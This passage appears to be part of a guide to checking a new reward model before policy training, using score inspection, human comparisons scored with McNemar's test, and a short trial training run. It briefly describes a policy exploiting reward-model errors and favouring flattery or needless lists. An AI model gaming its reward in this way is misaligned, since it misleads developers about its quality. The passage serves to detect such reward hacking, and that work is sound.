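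3. **Examine the scores.** Measure how much the new reward model's scores vary within each prompt, and read some of the highest-scoring responses for shared oddities, such as needless lists or flattery.
4. **Train briefly.** Run a short version of the planned policy training, save several checkpoints, and have people compare their responses with the starting policy's.

The second step often needs fewer human judgments than there are prompts. Suppose the old and new reward models pick the same response on 120 of the 300 prompts. People then have to compare only the other 180 pairs. If they prefer the new reward model's pick in 108 and the old one's in 72, McNemar's test gives (108 − 72)² / 180 = 7.2. This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the new reward model is probably better at choosing among this policy's responses.

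That result covers only the responses the policy writes now, so the short training run is also necessary. If the reward keeps rising while people like the responses less, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. The people's choices also provide new preference pairs. If the reward model's accuracy is 72% on pairs from the starting policy but 58% on pairs from a later checkpoint, it is becoming less accurate as the policy changes. The developer should then collect more preference data from the later checkpoint before continuing.

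If paying people to make all the comparisons is too expensive, a language model can make some of them. It should come from a different model family than the reward model and should not have labelled the reward model's training data.
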